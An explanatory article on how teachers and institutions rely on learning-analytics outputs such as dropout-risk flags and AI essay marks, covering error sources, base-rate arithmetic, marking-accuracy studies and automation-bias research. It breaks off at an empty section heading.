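# Trust in inaccurate learning analytics: how teachers and institutions treat scores as fact, and who is treated unfairly

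## What learning analytics are and what the claim about them says

Learning analytics means collecting and analysing data about learners to describe, predict or direct their learning. Many teachers encounter it as software that scores, ranks or labels their students. For example, public schools in Wisconsin receive a list twice a year that marks each student green, yellow or red for a low, moderate or high risk of dropping out, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The list comes from an early warning system, a tool that predicts which students are likely to fail or leave so that staff can step in. A counsellor who may never have met half the children on the list might respond to a red label by ringing the child's parents, finding a tutor, steering the child away from a hard course, or doing nothing.

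The field's scholarly body is the Society for Learning Analytics Research (SoLAR). SoLAR's *What is Learning Analytics?* repeats a definition from the field's first conference in 2011: measuring, collecting, analysing and reporting data about learners and their contexts, in order to understand and improve learning and the settings where it happens. That wording leaves out predictions about individuals, although SoLAR lists the search for students at risk of failing or dropping out among the commonest uses historically. (It considers other uses, such as quick personal feedback, more productive.)

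The definition is also less settled than it looks. *What is Learning Analytics?*, by Lang, Wise and colleagues, opens the field's 2022 handbook with a history instead of a dictionary definition. University finance offices borrowed data methods from business in the 1980s and 1990s, registrars took them up, and by the 2000s administrators were modelling enrolment and, tentatively, the risk of dropout. Universities then adopted learning management systems, the websites where students get course materials and hand in work, which log what each student does. Much of the data therefore exists because these systems happened to record it, and nobody had to decide first that it was good evidence of learning.

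### Four kinds of output

An output is whatever the software shows its user. Some outputs stay close to the data, and others require many assumptions. Mai, Köchling and Wehner, in *'This Student Needs to Stay Back'*, invented pupils for an experiment with German instructors, and one possible profile can be used to illustrate the difference. Layla is about twelve, her time on the learning platform rises only before exams, and she has taken 3 of the 18 online exams on offer.

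So far this is a record of activity, and it can be wrong. Layla may have used her sister's login or practised on paper, which the platform cannot track. But a teacher who doubts the record can look for the missing exams.

A dashboard label such as "low engagement" is an inference about a quality that the software can't observe directly. The log contains minutes and exam counts, and someone decided that these would stand for engagement. A pupil who prints the worksheets and finishes them at home gets the same score as a pupil who has given up. Mastery is also inferred, from answers that may include lucky guesses. The log can't settle whether these inferences are right, so a teacher would have to talk to the pupil or watch them work.

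A third possible output, "Promotion is endangered", is a prediction. It also assumes that Layla will have the same outcome as earlier pupils with similar figures, and that this year resembles theirs. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction, which runs the dropout list, also runs a system that predicts college enrolment. In its guidance to schools, the department explains that some students who look like good candidates for a four-year degree will be predicted not to enrol, because past students chose not to. A prediction like this can be accurate without measuring what the student could do.

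"Layla should repeat the year" is a recommendation, which assumes more than a prediction does. It depends on everything the prediction depended on, plus a belief about cause (repeating the year will help her) and a value judgement (the help is worth a lost year). In the Wisconsin department's milder example, a school can try a programme to improve attendance if a student has a high dropout risk and low attendance. This is sensible if the absences are driving the risk. If an illness in the family is causing both, the programme may be useless even if the prediction is right.

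Real platforms can mix these kinds on one screen. The platform in the German experiment displayed either "Promotion is endangered", which is a prediction, or "Promotion is recommended", which is a recommendation, in the same place. SoLAR divides analytics methods into descriptive, diagnostic, predictive and prescriptive, according to the question an analyst asks. It has no separate category for inferences about hidden qualities, which people can easily mistake for description when an engagement score appears beside a count of logins.

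### From raw data to the screen

Some invented numbers show how Layla's label might come about. Say the platform's makers have taken the records of earlier pupils and fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several measurements into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.5 − 0.3 × (exams taken) − 0.2 × (weekly hours on the platform)

With 3 exams and 1 hour a week, z is 0.4 and Layla's risk of not moving up is 0.60. That is above the threshold of 0.5, which the makers also chose, so she gets a flag and her teacher sees "Promotion is endangered".

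Uncertainty is lost at several points along this path, starting with the data. If Layla took five exams but two failed to upload, z should have been −0.2 and her risk 0.45, below the threshold. The formula gives the same result whether she skipped an exam or its record went missing.

The model's makers estimated the weights 0.3 and 0.2 from a limited number of pupils. A different year's intake would have produced somewhat different weights, so 0.60 is the middle of a range. Even if 0.60 is exactly right, four in ten pupils with Layla's figures do move up.

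The threshold then removes most of the remaining information. A pupil at 0.51 and a pupil at 0.95 receive the same flag, while a pupil at 0.49 receives none. Setting the threshold means choosing which mistakes to tolerate, since a lower one catches more struggling pupils but raises more false alarms. The teacher doesn't see this choice, only a phrase on the screen, often without the probability, the inputs or the date of the data.

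Designers could show more than a coloured dot. *An Umbrella Review on Learning Analytics Dashboards*, by Roy Chowdhury, De Santis and Minerva, covers 17 systematic reviews from 2015 to 2025 and finds that dashboards often use AI for prediction, with limited attention to making the predictions transparent. Designers have a practical excuse, because a counsellor with 300 students cannot read 300 probability ranges. Still, she cannot recover the information that earlier stages discarded by looking at the dot.

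### The claim in four steps

The case against trusting these outputs runs like this:

1. The outputs are often wrong.
2. Teachers and institutions act on them as if they were settled fact.
3. The resulting decisions change what students receive.
4. The burden falls unfairly.

Each step needs its own evidence, because a study of a model's accuracy doesn't show how teachers use it, and teachers who are found to defer to a model may be following good advice.

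The first two steps must also occur in the same cases, meaning that staff follow the outputs that are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and staff follow 80 of the 100. If staff reject outputs at random, they will act on about 16 of the wrong ones. If they reject exactly the 20 wrong ones, they act on none, and the tool does no damage. The overall compliance rate is 80% in both situations, so it can't distinguish them. Lang and colleagues describe the "human in the loop", a person who makes the decision that the software informs, as a working assumption of the field. The second step amounts to a doubt about whether that person catches the errors.

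At the third step, the effect on the student depends largely on what follows a flag. An unnecessary hour of tutoring does much less harm than being kept out of an advanced course. Ignoring the software can also do harm, because a struggling student gets no help if nobody acts on a correct warning. For some tools, this may be the more common failure. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that dashboards make teachers more aware of how students are doing but often don't do enough to support concrete action, and that most never get past the prototype stage.

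"Unfairly" in the fourth step covers two complaints. The first is that errors affect some groups of students more than others. The second is about who has to deal with an error, and whether that student has any way to contest it.

### What counts as treating an output as fact

The second step is about conduct, so the test for it has to be a test of what people do. A teacher treats Layla's label as fact when she does one or more of these things:

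- She does not check it, although a look at Layla's exercise book would take five minutes.
- She lets it outweigh contrary evidence, such as having watched Layla solve the same problems at the board.
- She passes it on without its uncertainty, so that a 60% risk becomes "will not pass" in a letter home.
- She leaves Layla to disprove it.

The first sign is the weakest of the four. Nobody checks everything, and skipping the check is reasonable when a decision has minor consequences and is easy to reverse. The last is the most serious because it turns a statistical guess into a presumption against a child.

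What people say about a tool is a poor guide to whether they rely on it. Reliance means acting on an output, whatever one says or believes about it. A counsellor who thinks little of a colour-coded list of students may still work through the names in red because her principal will ask about them. Michigan Virtual's *AI in Education* (2026), a survey of educators in that state, found that use of AI had grown since 2025 while trust in it had fallen. The survey covered AI in general and did not measure reliance on particular outputs, but its results are a reason not to infer what people do from what they say about trust.

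Following advice is also different from treating it as fact. A counsellor might follow the list because she has compared it with what happened to last year's students and found it more accurate than her own hunches. That is a good reason to follow it, and she can still change her mind about a particular child. *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (Schwartz, 2025) describes Jen Roberts, a San Diego English teacher who reads and scores each short piece of writing herself before asking an AI tool to score it by the same criteria. She then copies across the praise or criticism that fits her own score. She estimates that this can cut her grading time by 70% to 80%, so she uses the tool heavily, but she still decides the grade. If she saw the AI's score first, it would be harder to know whether the grade reflected her own judgement. In the extreme case, which psychologists call automation bias,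 people use an automated output as a substitute for seeking and weighing other information.

The German experiment provides an initial measure of how much an unexplained label can influence instructors. In the summer of 2020, Mai and colleagues showed 372 instructors two fictitious pupils at a time, over 16 rounds, and asked them to pick the better performer. The profiles varied in exams taken, platform activity, parental support, name and picture, and the platform's label. The researchers did not tell the instructors how the platform had arrived at the label. They used the instructors' choices to calculate each feature's share of influence. Exams taken had the largest share at 33%, followed by the label at 26% and platform activity at 21%.

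In the detailed scores, 3 exams counted for −75.7 points on average, 9 exams for 0.4 and 17 exams for 75.3. A favourable label added 57.6 points and an unfavourable one subtracted the same amount. A pupil with 3 exams and a favourable label therefore scores −18.1, while a pupil with 9 exams and an unfavourable label scores −57.2. Other things equal, the average instructor would prefer the first pupil, who had done a third as many exams. Only a large gap in exams reversed this, as when a pupil with 17 exams and the unfavourable label outscored one with 3 exams and the favourable label.

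That looks like the second sign on the list, a label outweighing contrary evidence. It doesn't show over-reliance, which means following a wrong output when one's own judgement or other evidence could have corrected it. The pupils were fictitious, so no label was right or wrong, and an instructor could reasonably suppose that the platform had information the profile left out. The number of exams a pupil has taken also doesn't show how well the pupil did in them, and the instructors had no pupils' work to check. The weight they gave the label varied a good deal from person to person.

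### How widely schools use these tools

Most recent surveys ask teachers whether they use "AI", which now usually brings chatbots to mind. Getting Down to Facts, a research project on California's schools, points out that AI has long included classification, prediction and recommender systems. A teacher who has never used a chatbot may still be using AI if they get a list each term of students predicted to be at risk.

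The nearest U.S. figure for such lists comes from the National Center for Education Statistics, the federal agency that surveys schools. In 2024–25, 62% of public schools used a universal screening tool that draws on student-level data to identify students at risk, according to Education Research Report's *June 2025 School Pulse Panel results* (2025), which reprints the agency's findings. Such a tool need not involve machine learning, and a rule that picks out everyone with ten absences might qualify.

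Estimates of AI use among teachers are high but vary. In 2024–25, 85% of US teachers used AI in class, according to *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), which counted anyone who reported at least one use from a long list. Gallup polling found that 59% of school educators had used AI in the past year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). Growth may have stalled, as educators' use held steady over the year to November (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

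Far fewer teachers use AI to grade or analyse student data than to prepare lessons. In the Walton Family Foundation's *Teaching for Tomorrow*, 16% of US teachers used it at least monthly to grade and 12% to analyse student data, against 37% to prepare lessons. Internationally, the OECD's *Teaching for today's world* found that about a third of teachers used AI in 2024. A quarter of those, or roughly one teacher in twelve, used it to review data on students' participation or performance, though the OECD expects that uptake has grown since. In American colleges, Tyton Partners (2025) found that only 3% of frontline staff used the AI features in their advising software. The others often didn't use them because of distrust, lack of training or poor integration with other systems.

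These low figures count deliberate use, but AI also reaches teachers who didn't choose it. Laird and colleagues found that 24% of teachers had seen AI added automatically to a tool they already used. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Ash and Senseman report that 58% of 2,069 US public school teachers surveyed in February and March 2026 had no guidance of any kind on using AI for grading and feedback. Fewer than one in ten had formal guidance on any single task, so most teachers have to decide for themselves when to check an output.

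## How an analytic output can be wrong and how much a warning should count

To decide when to check an output, a teacher needs to know roughly how it could be wrong and how often that happens. The source of an error determines who could notice it. If there is no time to investigate a warning, how seriously to take it depends on how often errors occur.

### Where the errors come from

Some outputs are wrong because the data are missing or mistaken. In 2025 a technical fault caused wrong scores on about 1,400 of the 750,000 AI-marked essays in Massachusetts's state tests, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). A teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit the essays. When the district's assistant superintendent re-marked three of them, two scores were off by a point or two and the third rose from 0 to 6 out of 7.

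That fault affected fewer than one essay in 500, but even a low error rate can affect many students, and scoring errors also happen without AI. In 2000, more than 47,000 Minnesota students received incorrect scores on a maths test (Bowman, 2000, *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes*). Of these, 7,930 were told they had failed when they had passed, and 54 seniors missed out on diplomas as a result. In 2006, the College Board, which runs the SAT, found 375 wrong scores in addition to the roughly 4,000 it had already admitted to. Its contractor had failed to recheck 27,000 tests, and suggested that moisture might have caused the errors (Honawar, 2006, *College Board Finds More SAT-Score Errors*). A wrong score of this kind looks the same as a correct one, so someone has to go back to the student's work to find it.

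Even with clean data, an output can be wrong if the software measures one thing and labels it as another, as with "low engagement". If a dashboard reports time logged in as "effort", the pupil with the most hours may be stuck, and a teacher who takes her hours as a sign of diligence will miss that she needs help.

Marking software can make a similar substitution. Xiaoming Zhai and colleagues at the University of Georgia used the language model Mixtral to grade middle-school pupils' answers about heat and particles. It often gave credit for keywords. If a pupil mentioned a rise in temperature, it credited them with understanding that the particles move faster, though a human reader couldn't infer that from the answer.

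A prediction can also be wrong for an individual when the data are right and the measures are sensible. Suppose a boy breaks his leg in October and misses six weeks. The software rates him as high risk because most earlier pupils with that many absences failed the year, but he keeps up from home and passes comfortably. The pattern holds for the group, but most of the earlier pupils had stopped coming for other reasons, and the attendance record doesn't include reasons. His teacher knows about the leg, so she is better placed to correct this error than she would be to correct a fault in the data.

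Finally, a school can set the threshold for reasons unrelated to need. A school with 60 tutoring places may choose a threshold that flags exactly 60 students. If its budget pays for only 30 places the next year, it raises the threshold and half the flags disappear, although the students are struggling as much as before. Rationing places by risk is reasonable, but a teacher may wrongly assume that a student without a flag is fine, when the school has simply run out of places. Money can also determine a threshold for a whole state, as when Nevada tied extra school funding to a cut-off on a risk score.

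### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical school with 1,000 students, 100 will not graduate. The school's early warning system flags 70 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 who will graduate.

| | Does not graduate | Graduates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 810 | 840 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90 flagged students who graduate are false positives, or false alarms. The 30 students who don't graduate and weren't flagged are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of graduates who get a flag, which is 90 out of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged students who don't graduate, which is 70 out of 160, or 44%.

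People easily confuse these last two measures. Although 56% of the flags are wrong, a vendor can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate of 10%, and a principal may take this to mean that only one flag in ten is wrong. Graduates outnumber non-graduates by nine to one, so the 10% of graduates flagged by mistake make up more than half the list.

Overall accuracy is even less informative. The tool is right about 70 non-graduates and 810 graduates, so its accuracy is 88%. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about all 900 graduates and reach 90%, without helping anyone. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed student and a false alarm, and when an outcome is rare, a tool can achieve high accuracy by flagging almost nobody.

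Now suppose that 250 of the 1,000 students will not graduate, and the tool still flags 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 175 non-graduates and 75 graduates, so precision rises to 70%. The tool is no better than before; precision rose because more of the students will not graduate. A precision figure from a district with many dropouts will therefore overstate how often flags are correct at a school with few.

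A tool's stated risks are well calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs among the students given each risk. Suppose the tool shows a risk of 44% beside each flagged name and 4% beside every other name. At the first school these figures are well calibrated, because 44% of flagged students and about 4% of the others (30 out of 840) don't graduate. At the second school the true shares are 70% and 10%, so the same figures are far too low. Good calibration isn't enough either, because a tool that showed 10% beside every name at the first school would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to help.

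Moving the threshold also changes these figures. If the first school lowers it so that the tool flags 85 of the 100 non-graduates and 270 of the 900 graduates, the tool misses 15 non-graduates instead of 30, but precision falls to 24%.

Counts like these pool all students, so they can hide differences in error rates between groups. They also depend on what the school does with the flags. If a flagged student gets a tutor and graduates as a result, the student is counted in the table as a false positive. A successful tutoring programme can therefore make a warning system look less precise than it is. To find out how many flagged students would have graduated without help, the school would need to compare them with similar students who got none.

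### How far a flag should move a teacher

A teacher looking at a single student can reach the same 44% by Bayes' rule, which gives the right amount by which to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Before she sees the flag, all she knows is that 100 students in 1,000 don't graduate, which makes the odds 1 to 9. Flags are seven times as common among students who won't graduate (70%) as among those who will (10%). This factor of 7 is the likelihood ratio, and it measures how strong the evidence is. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

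odds after the flag = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/9 × 7 = 7/9

Odds of 7 to 9 mean 7 chances in 16, or 44%. This matches the table because the flagged students are 70 non-graduates (100 × 0.7) and 90 graduates (900 × 0.1), a ratio of 7 to 9. At the second school, the odds start at 1 to 3 and end at 7 to 3, or 70%.

The absence of a flag is evidence too. The tool leaves 30% of non-graduates and 90% of graduates without one, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3. At the first school, this lowers the odds of not graduating to 1 to 27, a risk of just under 4%.

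A flag at the first school should therefore raise the teacher's estimate from 10% to 44%. That is a big change, and a teacher who ignores the flag is wasting good information, but the student is still more likely to graduate than not.

How she should respond to a 44% risk depends on how much an action could help or harm the student. With odds of 7 to 9, an action is worthwhile on average if it helps a student who needs it by more than 9/7 (about 1.3) times as much as it harms a student who doesn't. A phone call home easily meets this standard. Taking a student out of algebra may well not, since it could do lasting harm to someone who would have coped and may not even help someone who wouldn't have.

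She can also start from her own estimate of a student's risk instead of the school's average, so two teachers can reasonably respond quite differently to the same flag. Suppose she has taught a student for a year, has seen steady work, and would have put the risk at 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. The flag raises the odds to 1 to 7, a risk of 12.5%. If she had thought another student was as likely to leave as to graduate, the same flag would raise the risk to 88%.

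This works only if the flag adds information the teacher hasn't already counted. If she is already worried about a student's absences, and the tool raised the flag because of those absences, multiplying by the full 7 counts them twice. If she has all the tool's data and weighs them as well as the tool does, the flag shouldn't change her estimate. The rule also assumes her starting estimate is sound. If she has overlooked a quiet student's troubles, that estimate will be too low, and so will the result.

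With those provisos, Bayes' rule can be used to judge how much a teacher should rely on a flag. She relies on it too much if she changes her estimate of a student's risk by more than the likelihood ratio justifies, and too little if she changes it by less. To apply the rule, she needs to know the share of non-graduates that the tool catches and its false-positive rate, ideally for students like hers, but a coloured dot shows neither. The same arithmetic applies to other tools that sort students, including detectors of AI-written work.

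### How accurate automated marking is now

Automated marking is easier to test than dropout prediction, because researchers can compare the software's mark with a human mark for the same essay instead of waiting years for an outcome. The human mark is the one the student would otherwise have received, though it can also be wrong.

*AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026 by a Cambridge-led project called OpRaise, is one of the more careful tests of AI marking. For the study, 125 psychology students at three British universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked for their degrees. The researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark the essays. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the essays and picked the best version for each model. The AI matched the examiners' degree band (First, upper second, lower second, Third or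 Fail) between 35% and 65% of the time.

*Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), the full paper, followed in October and reports results for the essays not used to choose the instructions. A weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the right band for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The average gap between the AI's mark and the human one was about 5 points out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8 at Manchester Metropolitan.

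As with the tool that flags nobody, these figures need a baseline. At Cambridge, human markers gave 53% of the test essays a mark in the 60s, so a marker who gave every essay an upper second without reading it would have been right 53% of the time, compared with 63% for the AI. At Manchester Metropolitan, 36% of the essays were in the 60s, and the same method would have done about as well as the AI. The AI marks there still contained some information, since their correlation with the human ranking of the essays was 0.39 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation at Cambridge was 0.68.

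The models pulled marks towards the low 60s, so essays that examiners had marked below 50 got almost 12 points too many on average, and Firsts got almost 12 too few. Where examiners had placed two essays 10 points apart, the models typically placed them 2.5 to 3 points apart. The researchers told the models to avoid bunching their marks in the middle, but this improved none of them. A middling AI mark is weak evidence of an essay's quality, because strong and weak essays often receive one too.

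Having the same model mark an essay again would not reveal this, because the marks barely changed when the researchers had the models re-mark some of the essays several times. A second model wouldn't help much either. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of essays, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. The models also agreed with each other most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed with the examiners least.

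The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) described another finding as "style over substance", saying that AI gave higher marks for length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity. The October paper supports a narrower claim. Length and rich vocabulary went with higher marks from both humans and the AI, but sentence complexity raised the AI's marks and had no detectable relationship with the examiners'. A student with an elaborate style could therefore get a higher mark from the AI without understanding more psychology, so the AI's mark is another measure that doesn't match its name.

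### Newer models and other kinds of work

The OpRaise models date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared. In November, *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) tested 22 models on essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, which human raters had scored from 1 to 6. It measured agreement with the human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kappa penalises each error by the square of its size, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. Testing specialists usually want a kappa of at least 0.70 before they use an automated marker.

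Eighteen of the models were open-weight, so a school could run them on its own computers without sending students' writing to an outside company. None reached a kappa of 0.70. The best reached 0.604, and the models matched the human score exactly on 36% to 49% of essays, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary model, reached 0.748, almost the same as the 0.745 between human raters on this set of essays. But Rangel and Davalos tested the proprietary models on only 50 essays, and the plausible range for Fable is 0.59 to 0.85. The strongest models may now mark this kind of essay about as consistently as people do, but the sample is too small to establish that.

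The open-weight models also bunched their scores, giving a 2, 3 or 4 in 97% of cases, compared with 85% for the human raters. Essays that humans had scored 6 got an average of 4 from the models. A formula based only on word count, with cut-offs set using 100 human-scored essays, reached an agreement of 0.688 with the human scores, higher than any open-weight model. This also reflects poorly on the human scores, since length alone predicted them so well. Combining word count with the three best open-weight models raised agreement to 0.758. The models had ranked essays fairly sensibly but used the scale differently from the raters, and a modest number of local examples corrected much of the difference.

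Examples may also explain the best result for AI marking in a real course. *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (Heinrich, Baily and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 271 American undergraduates. For each short-answer question, the instructor marked about ten randomly chosen answers, which GPT-4 was given as examples before it marked the rest. The AI's marks tracked students' performance on other questions about as well as the instructors' marks did. Students were also slightly less likely to ask for a regrade when the AI had marked their answer, though regrade requests only reveal errors that students notice and dislike, not marks that were too high. Still, GPT-4, an old model, did well on short answers with a few local examples, while much newer models did poorly on long essays without any.

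The wider literature is just as uneven. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. They did not calculate an average because the studies differed so much in what they measured and reported.

Even the direction of the error varies. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) covers research co-authored by William Kay of Cardiff University, in which the AI typically marked more generously than humans. In the OpRaise tests, all three models were harsher than the examiners on average, as were 12 of the 18 open-weight models on the American essays. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) found that the size of a single model's error can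 vary too. On Estonian trial exams with a maximum of 27 points, GPT-4.1 gave 9th-graders 1.7 points too many and 12th-graders 4.7. A teacher therefore can't make one general correction for AI leniency or harshness, and would have to find out how a particular model marks a particular assignment.

### Human markers disagree too

Human marking is not reliable either. *Marking consistency metrics* (2016), from England's exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that senior examiners agree a "definitive" mark for some answers, which exam boards slip unannounced into examiners' ordinary work. In a later update, Ofqual estimated that a student's chance of receiving the definitive grade for a whole qualification ranged from 96% in a maths qualification to 52% in one for English language and literature. The chance of being within one grade was above 95% in every qualification it examined, according to the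 education magazine Tes.

Estonia's real school-leaving exams show the same problem. Two people mark each 12th-grade essay, and a third marks it if their scores differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that this happened with 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Few students appealed, but 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 led to a higher score.

Older studies that Corsi and colleagues cite found that two markers' scores correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory courses in British psychology degrees. The AI's 0.68 at Cambridge is within that range, its 0.48 at Nottingham is just above the bottom, and its 0.39 at Manchester Metropolitan is below it. Inconsistent human marks also make the AI look less accurate than it is. If two examiners' marks correlate at only 0.47, and their errors are independent and equally large, even a perfect marker would correlate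 with either of them at about 0.69 (the square root of 0.47). The OpRaise essays each had a single agreed mark, so the researchers couldn't work out how much of the disagreement between the AI and human marks came from the examiners.

This reply shows that a gap between AI and human marks isn't always the AI's error, but it doesn't show that the two are interchangeable. Ofqual's 52% can't be compared directly with the AI's 35% to 63%, because a qualification grade combines marks for many answers, while each OpRaise band came from one essay. Markers can also agree while rewarding the wrong things. For this reason, Williamson argues in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that agreement with human marks is not enough to justify AI marking. She finds no general case yet for using AI to mark high-stakes exams, and Ofqual's rules forbid using it as the sole marker.

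Human and AI errors also accumulate differently. Examiners differ in severity and in what they notice, so a second examiner can correct some of the first one's mistakes. A student who gets a harsh marker in one course may also get a generous one in the next. But a student who regularly writes First-class essays could expect to lose marks from all three OpRaise models in course after course.

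## Automation bias and other errors in using automated advice

A harsh AI mark or a mistaken flag does little harm if the person reading it notices the error. In the 1990s, psychologists began testing whether people notice such errors in aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over the job of watching the instruments. Kathleen Mosier, then at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, called the failure to notice them automation bias.

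Automation bias can produce two kinds of error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the automated aid didn't point it out. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. A teacher makes an error of omission if she overlooks a struggling pupil because the system didn't flag him. She makes an error of commission if she moves a capable pupil to a lower set because of a flag that the pupil's exercise book would have shown to be wrong.

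### Errors in the cockpit

In one early test, an alert system falsely indicated an engine fire while professional pilots were flying a simulator. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

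Errors of omission are harder to study, because people also miss things when no computer is helping them. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore compared people with and without an aid in an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and several gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced when they needed to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct.

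*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students faced 100 events with or without an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the gauges or map contradicted it.

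People who cite these results don't always give the same figures, and the confusion may have started with Skitka's own discussion. It gives the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events as 65%, but missing 2.44 of six events means an accuracy of 59%. The 65% is the share of wrong instructions that students followed.

The aid still helped on balance. Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 and students without it to 83.7. The aid gained its users about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and cost them about 6 on the 12 it got wrong. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the losses would have overtaken the gains once it failed on roughly one event in five. (This is approximate, partly because the researchers scored the unannounced events more leniently.)

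On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. So people can follow a tool when it is wrong even if they underestimate its reliability.

### Why people follow a wrong output

The simplest explanation is that people save effort, since watching the gauges seems pointless if the computer will report anything important. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for healthcare staff, adds that people often believe a machine's analysis is better than a human's. Someone who is saving effort won't look at contrary evidence, while someone who believes the machine's analysis is better may look at it and dismiss it.

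People also try less hard when they share a job with others, and Skitka suggests that they treat a computer as a teammate. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But only 39 students answered, and they did so after the flights, so some may have been explaining away their errors. In a second experiment, Skitka gave some students a co-pilot who was also responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. This could be because each person left the checking to the other or to the computer, but the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through.

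Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), give attention the central role in these errors. A person can look at a gauge without taking in what it shows, especially when another task is competing for attention. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, cites experiments in which people made the error even though they had opened enough information to see that the software was wrong, so telling them to check would have achieved little.

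Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because they think it misleads people about what causes these errors. Too much faith in the computer is one possible cause, but self-doubt is another. According to Aviation Today, a pilot who hasn't been following events closely may assume that he has fallen behind, not that the computer is wrong. A teacher with 150 pupils who sees a surprising flag might likewise conclude that she must have missed something.

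Automation bias persists when software becomes more accurate, and may get worse. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation is known to increase the bias, making users less able to spot the remaining failures. This fits with users trying to save effort, because someone who has checked fifty correct outputs has little reason to expect an error in the next one. Total errors can still fall, as they did with the flight simulator.

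### Evidence from medicine

Doctors who use diagnostic software are more like teachers than pilots, because they judge individual people and often have time to look at other evidence. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP’s Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) cites the best-known review, by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012), for the finding that clinicians dropped their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time. Patient Safety Solutions credits a separate 2014 paper by Goddard for another widely quoted figure, that wrong output raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

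Neither figure is directly comparable with the 65% from the flight simulator. The 6% to 11% counts only cases in which a clinician had already reached the right decision and then changed it. Someone who sees the computer's answer first may never form a decision of their own to change. The 26% is a relative increase, so if doctors would be wrong in 30% of cases without the software, wrong advice would raise this to about 38%.

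Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed later evidence and challenged the view that automation bias comes from doing several tasks at once, as pilots do. They found it in single tasks too, typically diagnoses in which the computer's answer was complicated to check. Few studies had tested the effect statistically against a control condition, so it is unclear in much of the literature how many of the errors the software caused.

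Studies of mammograms have found both kinds of error. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on health law, describes one study in which some readers of ambiguous scans took the lack of a computer prompt as reassurance that the patient didn't need further examination.

Dratsch and colleagues studied errors of commission by asking 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious each of 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

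Those drops are large, but they compare radiologists' performance with correct and incorrect suggestions. A correct suggestion probably helped some radiologists reach a rating they wouldn't have reached alone, so the harm from an incorrect suggestion is likely smaller when compared with having no suggestion. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

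Automation bias also seems to depend on who takes part in a study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it covered and none in four. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. People may be more careful when the work is their own, though the radiologists in Dratsch's study were experts too and still showed the bias.

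### When correcting an output takes effort

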